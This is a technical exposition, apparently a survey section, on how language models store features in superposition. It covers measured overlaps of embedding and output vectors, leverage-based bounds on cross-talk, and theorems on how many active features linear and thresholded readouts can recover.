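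Most classifiers, including language models, instead use cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a low probability for the correct class. Suppose that the class directions have length 1, the biases are zero, and the activation for class i is wᵢ times a number s. The loss is then

ln(1 + the sum of exp(−s(1 − ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩)) over all j ≠ i)

When s is large, the largest overlap dominates the sum, so the best arrangement is the spherical code with the smallest maximum overlap. The hexagon, with a maximum overlap of 1/2, is now much better than the two triangles, which have a maximum overlap of 1.

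Rankin's bounds therefore imply that the best arrangement is a simplex for up to d + 1 classes, and that the largest overlap can stay at zero for up to 2d classes. This result depends on the calculation's assumptions and does not prove that training finds the best arrangement.

The number of classes has no strict limit, even beyond 2d. In the plane, any number of distinct directions would work in exact arithmetic, because each class scores highest on its own activation. But the gap between the best and second-best scores shrinks quickly as directions are added. For 1,000 evenly spaced directions of length 1, the gap is about 0.00002.

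Ivanitskiy and colleagues distinguish neural collapse from superposition. In these classifiers, exactly one class is correct for each input, and only the highest score matters. A network that stores features in superposition often has to read several of them from the same activation.

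## Measurements of trained language models

Researchers have measured the overlap between vectors in trained language models for input token vectors, output token vectors, and feature directions extracted from activations. Where a comparison is possible, the trained vectors overlap about as much as random ones or more. Training may still arrange the vectors well, because those for related tokens may overlap for good reason and a suitable readout can cancel some kinds of overlap.

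### What random vectors give

The overlap of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The table gives four statistics for 32,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, which match the vocabulary size and width of Llama 2 7B.

| Statistic | Random value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap | 0 | Whether the vectors share a common direction |
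| Mean squared overlap | 1/d = 0.00024 | Average interference from one active feature |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 2/√d = 0.031 | The upper end of the range for ordinary pairs |
| Largest overlap | about 0.095 | The worst pair |

Only the largest overlap depends much on the number of vectors. It can also change while the others stay almost the same. If we replace one of the 32,000 vectors with a copy of another, the largest overlap rises to 1, but the mean squared overlap changes by less than one part in 100,000.

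In a trained model with a large vocabulary, the mean squared overlap can be far above the random value, but the total-overlap bound prevents it from being noticeably below that value.

### Output vectors and the loss

The last layer of a language model is a classifier with one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues scaled these vectors to length 1 and measured their overlaps in models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters.

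The mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/d as the models got wider, though the data were noisy and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them. The trend suggests that wider models spread their output vectors over the extra dimensions, since the mean squared overlap would stop falling if the vectors stayed in a fixed number of dimensions. But random vectors also follow this trend, so the trend is not evidence of a learned arrangement.

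Liu and colleagues also tested whether interference could explain why wider models predict text better. They measured the models' loss on four text collections and fitted

loss = C/d^a + constant

with the same C and a throughout, and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 that they found in toy networks. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width divides the first term by 1.88 instead of 2. They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for the Chinchilla models.

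To connect the loss with overlaps, they considered a final activation that points exactly along the correct token's output vector. If all output vectors have length s, the loss is the same logarithm of a sum of exponentials as for the classifiers above. When s times every overlap is small, expanding the exponentials gives a term proportional to the sum of the squared overlaps, which is about N/d. The approximation fails for closely related tokens. For s = 10 and an overlap of 0.5, exp(s⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩) is 148, but its second-order expansion gives only 18.5.

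The measured exponent is consistent with interference as the cause, but it is weak evidence for it. Wider models in these families usually also have more layers, and their parameter counts grow roughly as d^2.5. Any mechanism that made the loss fall as the parameter count to the power −0.36 would produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss, and suggest that its contribution may shrink at a similar rate because designers balance depth against width. Training models that differ only in width would be a better test.

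The comparison also treats tokens as the features. If tokens were the only features, the part of the loss caused by interference should vanish once d reached the size of the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues note that language may contain more independent features than tokens, in which case the trend could continue past that point.

### Token embeddings in 45 models

Guha measured the overlaps between embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, in 45 models. For each model, Guha calculated a threshold equal to the mean overlap plus two standard deviations. The threshold is meant to roughly separate unrelated tokens from related ones such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Guha also used it to estimate how much overlap the model tolerates between features, but acknowledged that applying it to features rests on a hypothesis.

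The models fell into two classes. The threshold was between 0.044 and 0.1 in 31 of them and above 0.2 in the other 14. The table compares some of these thresholds with 2/√d, the value for random vectors.

| Model | Width d | Threshold | Random value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
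| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 896 | 0.360 | 0.067 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.999 | 0.036 | 28 |

All 45 models have a higher threshold than random vectors of the same width, yet Guha concludes that training packs embeddings far better than chance. Guha bases this on Llama 2 7B, which has 32,000 tokens and a threshold of 0.0645. Guha's formula gives a maximum of only about 277 random vectors at a tolerance of 0.0645, so training seems to have fitted in more than 100 times as many.

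But the formula applies to the largest overlap in a set, and many pairs of embeddings exceed the threshold of 0.0645. If the overlaps roughly follow a bell curve, about 2 percent of the 512 million pairs, or some 12 million, exceed it. Among 32,000 random vectors of the same width, only about 9,000 pairs would.

The same reasoning would imply that random vectors pack better than chance. A random set of any size has a threshold of about 2/√d, but Guha's formula allows fewer than four random vectors at that tolerance, whatever the width d. Llama 2 7B's embeddings have a threshold of 0.0645, about twice the 0.031 of random vectors of the same width.

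Guha also observes that among the models with low thresholds, wider ones tend to have lower thresholds, and suggests that larger models tend toward stricter orthogonality. However, random vectors also become more nearly perpendicular as the width grows, and they do so faster than the embeddings. In the Llama 3.1 family, the ratio of the threshold to the random value rises from 1.8 in the smallest model to 3.1 in the largest.

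The thresholds may be low because training starts from random embeddings, which are already nearly perpendicular. Guha notes that training changes this structure only modestly. The main changes are a slight shift towards positive overlaps and a longer tail of related tokens.

### A shared direction

Embeddings are anisotropic if they point in some directions more often than others. The simplest case is a component that all the vectors share, and the mean overlap measures its size. In a large set, the mean overlap is almost exactly the squared length of the average vector. This follows from the same sum used in the proof of Rankin's first bound.

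In the models with high thresholds, Guha found mean overlaps typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Overlaps in this range mean that the average of the unit-length embeddings has a length between 0.32 and 0.95, compared with about 0.006 for 32,000 random unit vectors.

Nearly all the models in this class are tied, meaning they use one matrix for both input and output vectors. In untied models, the input and output vectors for the same token are largely perpendicular, so a tied model's single matrix has to serve two rather different purposes. Tying does not fully explain the difference, because a few tied models have low thresholds and some untied ones have high thresholds. The models with high thresholds are also mostly narrow, with widths of at most 3,584.

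The high mean overlaps do not show that these models lack superposition at the embedding level. Guha takes them as clear evidence that they do, on the grounds that vectors that overlap this much cannot serve as distinguishable directions. But adding the same vector to every output vector changes all the scores by the same amount, so softmax gives the same probabilities. A shared component in the output vectors therefore does no harm, which may be why tied models often have one.

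At the input, each position in the text receives one embedding, so a component shared by all embeddings adds the same vector at every position. A readout can cancel it by subtracting a constant. Subtracting the average vector before measuring the overlaps would separate this harmless overlap from the kind that makes tokens hard to tell apart. Gemma 7B is a working language model despite its threshold of 0.999, so a high threshold alone does not show that a model's tokens are indistinguishable.

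The high thresholds also limit how we can interpret the 1/d trend in output vectors. If the mean overlap plus two standard deviations equals ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the mean squared overlap is at least ε²/5. For the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, this minimum is 23, 21 and 18 times 1/d. If these models are tied, like most others in their class, the minimum also applies to their output vectors. Their squared overlaps could then be about 20 times larger than those of random vectors and still fall roughly in proportion to 1/d, as Liu and colleagues found.

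### The best linear readout

Overlaps matter directly only if the network stores and reads each feature along the same direction. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) study networks that may use different directions for the two. Suppose a network stores feature i along wᵢ and reads it along rᵢ, scaled so that ⟨rᵢ, wᵢ⟩ = 1. The cross-talk from feature j to feature i is then ⟨rᵢ, wⱼ⟩.

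Like a Gram matrix, the N by N table of all these inner products has rank at most d and ones on its diagonal. The total-overlap bound follows from these two facts alone, so even with separate reading directions, the squared cross-talk over all i ≠ j adds up to at least N(N − d)/d. The scaling condition is needed because shrinking rᵢ would otherwise make the cross-talk arbitrarily small, while also shrinking the signal by the same factor.

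Separate reading directions can, however, do better than plain inner products for a particular set of vectors. Let F be the sum of the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ, as in the proof about feature capacity, and suppose the vectors span the whole space. Feature i's total squared cross-talk is rᵢᵀFrᵢ − 1. Minimizing this while keeping ⟨rᵢ, wᵢ⟩ = 1 gives

rᵢ = F⁻¹wᵢ/ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ

The number ℓᵢ is called the leverage of feature i, and the smallest possible cross-talk for that feature is 1/ℓᵢ − 1. A linear readout can remove all the interference when the leverage is 1, but little of it when the leverage is near 0. The leverages add up to d, so their average is d/N.

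Summing each feature's smallest possible cross-talk gives a lower bound specific to the set, the sum of 1/ℓᵢ minus N. This equals the general lower bound N(N − d)/d when all the leverages are equal and is higher otherwise. The ratio of the two bounds therefore measures how unevenly leverage is distributed across the set, and features with very low leverage affect it most.

For three directions at 120 degrees in the plane, each leverage is 2/3 and the ratio is 1. If two of the directions coincide and the third is perpendicular to them, the leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The total cross-talk is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and the general floor is 1.5, so the ratio is 4/3.

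A shared component barely affects this ratio. Suppose every vector has the same component along one direction, and the remaining parts are spread evenly over the other d − 1 dimensions and average to zero. Every vector's leverage is then exactly d/N and the ratio is 1, even if the mean overlap is 0.9. The best reading directions mostly avoid the shared direction, which would cause heavy interference if features were read with plain inner products.

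### Random sets already reach the floor

Borobia and colleagues show that random sets of vectors also have cross-talk close to the floor, the lowest possible value, because independent random vectors in high dimensions all have nearly the same leverage. A trained set close to the floor is therefore not necessarily well designed. For seven random sets with between 4.5 and 85.3 times as many vectors as dimensions, the ratio was between 1.0000 and 1.0005.

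When features are read out with plain inner products, a random set with 4.5 vectors per dimension has an average cross-talk about 29 percent above the general lower bound. The best linear readout removes nearly all of this excess.

A set of vectors can also reach the floor and be useless. For example, several copies of the same orthonormal basis have equal leverages, so their ratio is exactly 1, but no decoder can tell which copy of a direction is active. To show that training found a good arrangement, one therefore has to compare the features with the same number of random vectors of the same width, and also show that the features can be told apart.

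Borobia and colleagues made the comparison for 40 published matrices. Twenty-four came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. The other 16 came from LFM2.5-350M, a language model that combines convolution with attention. These 16 contain the directions along which the model's neurons write to the residual stream. The researchers scaled every direction to length 1.

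All 40 matrices had a higher ratio than random sets of the same shape.

| Set of directions | Ratio to the general floor |
|---|---|
| Random vectors | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| Dictionaries from an untrained SmolLM2-135M | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| The 40 published matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

EleutherAI, a research group, trained sparse autoencoders on ten layers of the small language model SmolLM2-135M and on the same layers of a copy with random weights, using identical methods and data. The dictionaries from the trained model had higher ratios in all ten layers. Most of the unevenness therefore probably comes from something the language model learned, not from fitting a sparse autoencoder alone. This evidence comes from only one pair of models.

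The ratio varied more with the layer than with the size of the dictionary. For Qwen3-8B, it was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer. For one layer of Pythia-160m, it stayed between 1.067 and 1.075 as the dictionary grew sixteenfold.

Even the highest ratio means only 20 percent more average cross-talk than the general floor. However, a few features can have very low leverage without much effect on the average. Borobia and colleagues also used leverage to calculate how many features must be active at once before at least one feature cannot be reliably detected by any linear readout with a cutoff. For the published matrices, the number was 13 to 45, which is 4 to 40 lower than for random sets of the same shape. These are worst cases, which may be rare in real text.

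The ratio also gives every pair of features equal weight. In a real model, cross-talk between two features causes errors only when they occur in certain combinations. If two features are never active together, a network may be able to give them similar directions with little added error. A dictionary can also contain directions that its autoencoder never uses, and these change the leverage of all the others without affecting any reconstruction.

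Training can bring a set of feature vectors closer to the floor than a random set. Borobia and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task with twice as many features as dimensions. At a width of 50, networks trained to reduce the fourth power of the error had a ratio of 1.0006, compared with 1.0187 for random sets. Networks trained on the squared error had a ratio of 18.6, mainly because their feature vectors had very different lengths. At a width of 200, random sets already had a ratio of 1.0049, so training could improve little on this measure.

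### Overlaps between dictionary directions

The overlaps in a dictionary depend partly on the method that produced it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares standard sparse autoencoders with one based on matching pursuit, which selects directions one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. The distribution of overlaps in the standard dictionaries had a sharp peak at zero, while the matching-pursuit dictionary contained more closely aligned directions.

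The proposed explanation is that a standard sparse autoencoder computes all its features at once, so overlapping directions interfere. Matching pursuit can separate similar directions if they are not active on the same input. A peak at zero may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the language model. The peak alone is also not evidence of careful packing, because random directions in high dimensions produce one too.

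The measured overlaps also depend on the settings used within one method. In a toy model with 50 features in 40 dimensions, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) varied how many directions the autoencoder could use for each input. The overlaps between the learned directions were lowest when this number roughly matched the number of active features. For a real language model, nobody knows the correct number in advance.

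Some studies also select directions for low overlap. For a simulation, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) took a dictionary of about 16,000 directions from Gemma 3 270M, which has a width of 640, and kept a subset in which every pair overlapped by less than 0.2. Among 16,000 random directions of that width, only about 45 of the roughly 130 million pairs would overlap by more than 0.2 in absolute value. The simulation's low overlaps result from the selection, so they do not measure how the model arranges its features.

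### Dictionary size is not a feature count

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before training it, so dividing that size by the model's width does not measure the number of features per dimension. The Pythia-160m dictionaries that Borobia and colleagues examined have 5.3, 42.7 or 85.3 directions per dimension for the same layer. The largest has sixteen times as many directions as the smallest, although the model and its features are the same.

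A dictionary can split one feature across several directions and miss other features. Good scores on the usual tests do not show how many of its directions are real. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which autoencoders had to keep their directions close to random starting values, yet scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of these tests.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, producing the best-known large dictionaries. Anthropic has not published the model's width, so the ratio of features to dimensions can't be calculated from this result. Guha writes that the width is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of features, which is plausible.

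Having more feature directions than dimensions proves only that the directions cannot all be exactly perpendicular. Guha also argues that so many features in so few dimensions must be nearly perpendicular, but millions of directions could instead form tight clusters, with large overlaps inside each cluster. Only measuring the angles can show which arrangement a dictionary has.

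## Recovery theorems: one fixed linear readout

Stored features are useful only if later layers can read them back. The simplest method is a linear readout. If it has to work for every combination of k active features, the width it needs grows roughly with k², but only with the logarithm of the number of features stored.

### The coherence guarantee

If a network stores feature i along wᵢ and reads it along rᵢ, the reading is again a signal plus interference:

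⟨rᵢ, h⟩ = ⟨rᵢ, wᵢ⟩xᵢ + the sum of ⟨rᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ over all j ≠ i

The reading error is the difference between the reading and the true value xᵢ, and η will stand for the largest reading error allowed.

If the vectors have length 1 and rᵢ = wᵢ, the signal is exactly xᵢ. The reading error is then at most μ times the sum of the absolute values of the other features. *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation* (Nelson, Nguyễn and Woodruff, 2012) proved this for databases that servers compress before sending to a central machine. If at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, the reading error is at most kμ.

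When active features have the value 1, a reading error below 1/2 is enough to tell them from inactive ones. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) uses this rule for a method of computing that represents a set of symbols by the sum of their vectors. The table shows the rule applied to the algebraic sets in 4,096 dimensions.

| Set | Features N | Coherence at most | Largest k with kμ below 1/2 |
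|---|---|---|---|
| Kerdock | 8.4 million | 1/64 | 31 |
| BCH, t = 2 | 16.8 million | 1/32 | 15 |
| BCH, t = 3 | 69 billion | 1/16 | 7 |
| BCH, t = 4 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3/32 | 5 |
| BCH, t = 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1/8 | 3 |

The Welch bound limits this guarantee. When N is much larger than d, the coherence μ is at least about 1/√d, so keeping kμ at or below η requires d to be at least about k²/η². For 100 active features and a reading error of 1/2, d must be at least about 40,000.

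With fewer dimensions, the guarantee fails, but the readout may still work. Shi and colleagues point out that this argument does not give a lower bound for every linear method. Interference from different features can cancel, and a readout that uses different directions from those used for storage can avoid some of the overlap.

### Upper and lower bounds on the width

At the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Garg and colleagues presented a bound that covers every linear readout. They distinguish linear representation, in which features are encoded as a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility. Features are linearly accessible if one fixed set of reading directions keeps every reading error below η for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers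 routinely treat linear representation as if it guaranteed accessibility.

Garg and colleagues ask how small d can be if we may choose both the storing and the reading directions. For a fixed reading error, they prove that

- a width of order k² ln N is enough, and
- a width of order (k²/ln k) · ln(N/k) is necessary.

The second result requires η > √5 · k^(3/2)/√N, or equivalently N > 5k³/η². Shi and colleagues state the conditions more cautiously, with η fixed below 1/2, k at least 2 and at most of order ln N, and N sufficiently large.

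The proof that on the order of k² ln N dimensions are enough uses random directions. By the union bound, N vectors with random signs as coordinates can have coherence at most η/k if d is about 4k² ln(N)/η². Reading each feature along its own direction then gives an error of at most k · η/k = η.

For a million features, ten of them active, and a reading error of 1/2, this formula gives about 22,000 dimensions. Doubling the number of stored features adds only about 1,100 dimensions, but doubling the number of active features quadruples the total. For a fixed number of active features k, the number of features that a linear readout can handle therefore still grows exponentially with the dimension d.

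The constant in the formula is far from optimal. Two Kerdock sets in separate blocks of 1,024 dimensions contain 1.05 million lines with a coherence of 1/32. A million features can therefore fit in 2,048 dimensions, with a reading error of at most 0.31 when ten are active.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about ln k. Nelson and colleagues describe constructions from error-correcting codes that remove this gap in some cases. For a fixed reading error, these constructions need a width of order k²(ln N/ln k)². If N is a fixed power of k, this width and the lower bound are both of order k².

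The next layer can read any one of exponentially many features, but it does not necessarily read them all. Garg and colleagues note that a layer with a few thousand neurons computes only a few thousand inner products, so it must do more than extract features one by one.

### Proof of the lower bound

Let M be the N by N matrix of inner products ⟨rᵢ, wⱼ⟩, which has rank at most d. Activating feature i alone shows that the diagonal entry of row i is within η of 1. Activating k other features instead, each with value 1, shows that any k off-diagonal entries in the row sum to between −η and η.

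Suppose some row i had 2k off-diagonal entries larger than η/k in absolute value. At least k of them would have the same sign, and activating those k features would push the reading of feature i beyond η in absolute value, although its true value is zero. So to prove the theorem, we only need to show that such a row exists whenever d is too small.

Alon's rank bound for matrices close to the identity guarantees large off-diagonal entries when the rank is small. Applied to the whole table, it would guarantee only one, which is not enough. Garg and colleagues instead apply it to every group of r = N/(4k + 1) features. Each group has its own r by r table, also of rank at most d. If d is less than a certain constant times

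k² ln(r) / (η² ln(k/η))

then every such table contains an off-diagonal entry larger than η/k. (The constant depends on how close η is to 1.)

We now draw a graph with a point for each feature, and join two features if either interferes with the other by more than η/k. Any r features include at least one joined pair. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of edges such a graph can have. We reach this minimum by dividing the points into r − 1 equal groups and joining all the points within each group, which gives each point about N/r − 1 = 4k neighbours.

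The graph therefore has at least about 2kN edges. Each edge corresponds to a large entry in at least one of two rows, so the N rows have at least 2k large entries on average. Some row must have at least 2k of them, which is a contradiction.

### A simpler argument with definite numbers

The theorem leaves its constant unspecified, but the total-overlap bound gives an explicit limit. Suppose every reading error is below 1/2, and rescale each row of M so that its diagonal entry is 1. The absolute values of any k off-diagonal entries in a row then sum to less than 1, because the active features may have either sign. If N is larger than k², the sum of the squares of a row's off-diagonal entries is largest when those entries are all equal, so it is less than (N − 1)/k².

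But the total-overlap bound also holds for separate reading directions, so the squares in some row must add up to at least (N − d)/d. Combining the two facts gives

d > N / (1 + (N − 1)/k²)

When N is much larger than k², the right-hand side is close to k². So in 4,096 dimensions, no linear readout for a million or more features can keep every reading error below 1/2 with more than 64 active features. The Kerdock set keeps every error below 1/2 with 31 active features, about half the limit.

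Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million features with 100 active at once. They calculate that a linear readout would need about 20,000 dimensions, far more than the 4,096 of a typical transformer, while nonlinear methods would need about 920. They get the 20,000 figure by setting the unknown constant in Garg and colleagues' lower bound to 1. That theorem also doesn't cover this example, because for a reading error of 1/2 it requires more than 20 million features.

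The conclusion about linear readouts is still correct. The simpler argument shows that this example needs more than 9,900 dimensions. A Kerdock set in 65,536 dimensions has coherence 1/256, which gives a reading error of at most 0.39. The smallest sufficient width is therefore between 9,900 and 65,536.

### Adding a cutoff or an activation function

Many features are either present or absent, and a network may only need to detect them. Garg and colleagues show that this does not make the problem much easier. They consider features with values 0 and 1 and give each its own cutoff. A feature's reading only has to be above its cutoff when the feature is active and at or below it otherwise. For k below √N, the required width is again at least of order (k²/ln k) · ln(N/k).

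Alon's bound, as they apply it, requires N to be more than about 4k³. For larger k, the argument from total overlap gives a limit of the same order, so their result still holds. The result implies that, with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, no choice of cutoffs can work for every combination of more than 65 active features.

The same limit applies if the network adds a bias to each inner product and then applies an increasing activation function. If the output is positive exactly when the feature is active, the inner product must be larger whenever the feature is active than whenever it is inactive, because the function never reverses the order of its inputs. A cutoff on the inner product would therefore detect the feature just as well.

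This result is compatible with the toy autoencoders, where a ReLU greatly reduced the error, because those networks minimized the average error and most inputs had few active features. Two features in opposite directions, for example, still cancel when both are active. Under the theorem, any such failure counts, however rare the combination is.

### What accessibility implies about angles

Linear accessibility only weakly constrains the angles between stored features. Garg and colleagues show that features can be linearly accessible even when all their storing directions nearly coincide, all their reading directions nearly coincide, and each feature's storing direction is almost perpendicular to its reading direction.

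In a slightly simplified version of their construction, we start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, c_N and add two new axes, a and b. Feature i is stored along cᵢ + 3a and read along cᵢ + 3b. Since a and b are perpendicular to each other and to all the other vectors,

⟨cᵢ + 3b, cⱼ + 3a⟩ = ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩

so every reading is the same as before. But any two storing directions now overlap by about 0.9, and a feature's storing and reading directions overlap by only 0.1.

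The construction needs vectors longer than 1. If no storing or reading vector is longer than 1, then as the reading error approaches zero, each feature's storing and reading directions must converge, and different features must become perpendicular. At realistic errors, this restriction is loose. Garg and colleagues prove that the overlap of two storing directions is at most 0.15 for a reading error of 0.01, and at most 0.55 for a reading error of 0.1.

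Sparse autoencoders also have separate weights for reading features and for writing them back. According to Garg and colleagues, this has caused confusion about which weights are the true feature directions. In their framework, a feature has a storing direction and a reading direction, which can differ.

### Most combinations instead of all

The factor k² comes from the worst combinations, in which all the interference has the same sign. With random directions, positive and negative terms usually cancel in part, so the typical interference from k features of size 1 is only √(k/d).

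Suppose we choose the k active features first and then draw the directions at random. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* shows that the probability of any inactive feature having interference above η is at most

2N exp(−dη²/(2k))

A width of order k ln N is therefore enough. At d = 4,096, with a million features and a reading error of 1/2, the formula allows 26 active features with a 99 percent chance of success. The coherence guarantee allows only four for the same random set, whose coherence is about 0.116.

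*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) extends this result to active features with any values between −1 and 1 and to activations with added noise. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, failure rates approached the theoretical estimate as failures became rare. The simulations used random directions and randomly chosen active features, so they test the formula but not trained networks.

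Vompa argues that networks usually operate in this regime, where only the current input matters. That would be true if the active features were independent of the directions. In a trained network they aren't, because training sets the directions using the same kind of text that later activates the features. Nelson and colleagues describe a similar problem with databases, where a guarantee for inputs chosen in advance may no longer hold if later inputs depend on earlier readings. The dependence between features and directions can also help a network, as with "December" and "Christmas".

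Similar results hold for some directions that are not random. *Why Gabor Frames?* (Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour, 2010) proves that taking inner products and applying one cutoff can identify the active features for most combinations when k is as large as order d/ln d. The coherence guarantee stops at about √d active features, a limit the paper calls the "square root bottleneck". For the result to hold, the active values must be of similar size, the coherence must be about 1/√d, and each vector's overlaps with the others must nearly cancel on average. The paper's main example is a set of d² vectors with complex coordinates.

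### Total error over all features

A different way to judge a readout is to add up the squared errors of all N readings. Suppose the features vary independently around zero with the same variance, and measure the error in units of that variance. Shi and colleagues derive two limits on the average total error:

- any linear readout: at least N − d
- reading along the features' own unit directions: at least N(N − d)/d

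The first limit follows from rank, as it did for classifiers with too many classes. M has rank at most d, and the squared distance from the identity to the nearest matrix of rank at most d is N − d. The second limit is the total-overlap bound again.

A tight frame reaches both limits. Its best linear readout uses the features' own directions but multiplies every reading by d/N, which reduces the interference along with the signal. For three vectors at 120 degrees in the plane, this factor is 2/3 and lowers the total error from 1.5 to 1.

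For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, even the best linear readout leaves 99.6 percent of the total variance unexplained. Reading each feature along its own direction gives a total error of at least 243 million, compared with one million for always guessing zero.

But these limits also apply to sparse features, and they do not contradict the recovery theorems. Suppose each of the million features is active with probability 1 in 100,000 and, when active, equals 1 or −1 at random. About ten are active at once, so always guessing zero gives an average total squared error of 10. The best linear readout lowers this only to 9.96. If the feature directions form a tight frame, reading each feature along its own direction gives an error of about 2,400.

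That total is spread over a million readings, so a typical reading is off by only about 0.05. The active features still have readings close to 1 or −1, and a cutoff at 1/2 in absolute value would almost always find them. The recovery theorems limit the largest single error, while the total also includes a million small errors that the cutoff would remove.

If all the features vary on every input, the typical error in reading one feature is about 16 times as large as that feature's own variation, and no cutoff can separate the signal from the interference.

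## Recovery theorems: nonlinear readout, sparsity and counting limits

A linear readout that must work for every combination of k active features needs a width of roughly k². If rare failures are acceptable, an inner product followed by a cutoff needs a width that grows only in proportion to k. With a million features stored in 4,096 dimensions, the readout with a cutoff can usually identify about 40 to 55 active features at once.

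### Two features in one dimension

The smallest toy autoencoder could store two features in opposite directions along one dimension, with h = x₁ − x₂. If each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the best linear estimate of x₁ is p + h/2. When p is small, this is about 1/2 if only the first feature is active and about −1/2 if only the second is.

The factor of 1/2 is a compromise, because a larger factor would bring the true signal closer to 1 but also increase the false signal from the other feature. This tradeoff is why a linear readout explains only half the variance of x₁, however rare the features are.

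The estimate ReLU(h) avoids this compromise. Shi and colleagues calculate that it explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 89 percent at p = 0.1 and 99 percent at p = 0.01.

Researchers often look for a feature by fitting a linear readout, called a linear probe, to a network's activations. Here, a linear probe would miss half the variance of a feature that a single ReLU recovers almost perfectly, so a low probe score does not prove that a feature is missing.

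### Inputs that no decoder can separate

With three feature directions at 120 degrees in the plane, h is zero both when all three features are equally active and when none is. Every decoder therefore produces the same output for both inputs, so making the features stronger only increases the error.

For features that are either 0 or 1, rotating one of the three directions by one degree removes the exact collision, so all eight combinations give different points. But the point for all three features is then only 0.017 from the point for none. A decoder needs enough precision to separate them, and a little noise would hide the difference.

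### Why random interference partly cancels

With random directions, the typical interference from k active features of value 1 is only √(k/d), because each feature adds a false signal with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and the variances of independent signals add up to k/d.

The directions in a trained network are fixed, but interference can still cancel if the active features vary at random. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse the case where each of N features is active independently with probability p, so k = pN are active on average.

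The interference with a given feature then has a constant average, which a bias can remove. Its variance is p(1 − p) times the sum of that feature's squared overlaps with the others. In a tight frame of unit vectors, the squared overlaps of any vector with the whole set, including itself, add up to N/d. The variance is therefore at most pN/d = k/d, the same as for random directions.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues turn this variance into a guarantee by using Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of small independent terms is far from its average, and then a union bound over all N readings. They conclude that if the frame is tight, its coherence is well below 1/ln N, and k is small compared with d/ln N, then inner products followed by a bias and a ReLU identify exactly the active features with high probability.

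The constants in this theorem make it weak at the width of a real model. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions and a 1 percent chance of failure, the theorem requires a coherence below 0.039, while random directions have a coherence of about 0.116. Random directions would meet this requirement only above about 36,000 dimensions.

The theorem does apply to 245 of the bases in a Kerdock set, which together form a tight frame of about a million vectors with a coherence of 1/64. It allows an average of 16 active features, while the coherence guarantee allows any combination of up to 31.

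### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

A simpler estimate treats the interference as normally distributed with variance k/d. With a cutoff of 1/2, a given inactive feature then causes a false positive with probability of at most about exp(−d/(8k)). The expected number of false positives among N features stays below 1 if

k < d/(8 ln N)

For d = 4,096 and N = 1,000,000, ln N is 13.8 and the formula allows 37 active features. The interference then has a standard deviation of 0.095, so the cutoff is 5.3 standard deviations above zero. The exponential overstates the chance of a false positive about fourteenfold, so the expected number of false positives is about 0.07, and the readout makes no errors on about 93 percent of random combinations.

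The number of stored features hardly affects the result.

| Stored features N | ln N | Active features k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.8 | 37 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 24 |
| 1 trillion | 27.6 | 18 |

Storing a thousand times as many features reduces k by only a third. Doubling the width doubles k.

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for random directions with normally distributed coordinates, this estimate is exact in the limit as both k and N/k grow. The probability that every reading is correct approaches 1 if d is larger than 8k ln N by any fixed percentage, and 0 if d is smaller by any fixed percentage.

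They also show that 1/2 is not the best cutoff. There are far more inactive features than active ones, so the largest false signal is usually larger than the largest loss of true signal. Raising the cutoff to balance the two reduces the required width to

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln N))²

When ln k is much smaller than ln N, this is close to 2k ln N, a quarter of the previous width. The saving is smaller at realistic sizes. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.62 lets k rise from 37 to about 55 at the same success rate.

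False positives soon become common as the number of active features grows. If 100 of the million features are active, a cutoff of 1/2 classifies 99.9 percent of features correctly but produces about 690 false positives. The share of correct readings is therefore misleading when almost all features are inactive. Raising the cutoff to 0.65 would leave about 16 false positives and miss about one active feature.

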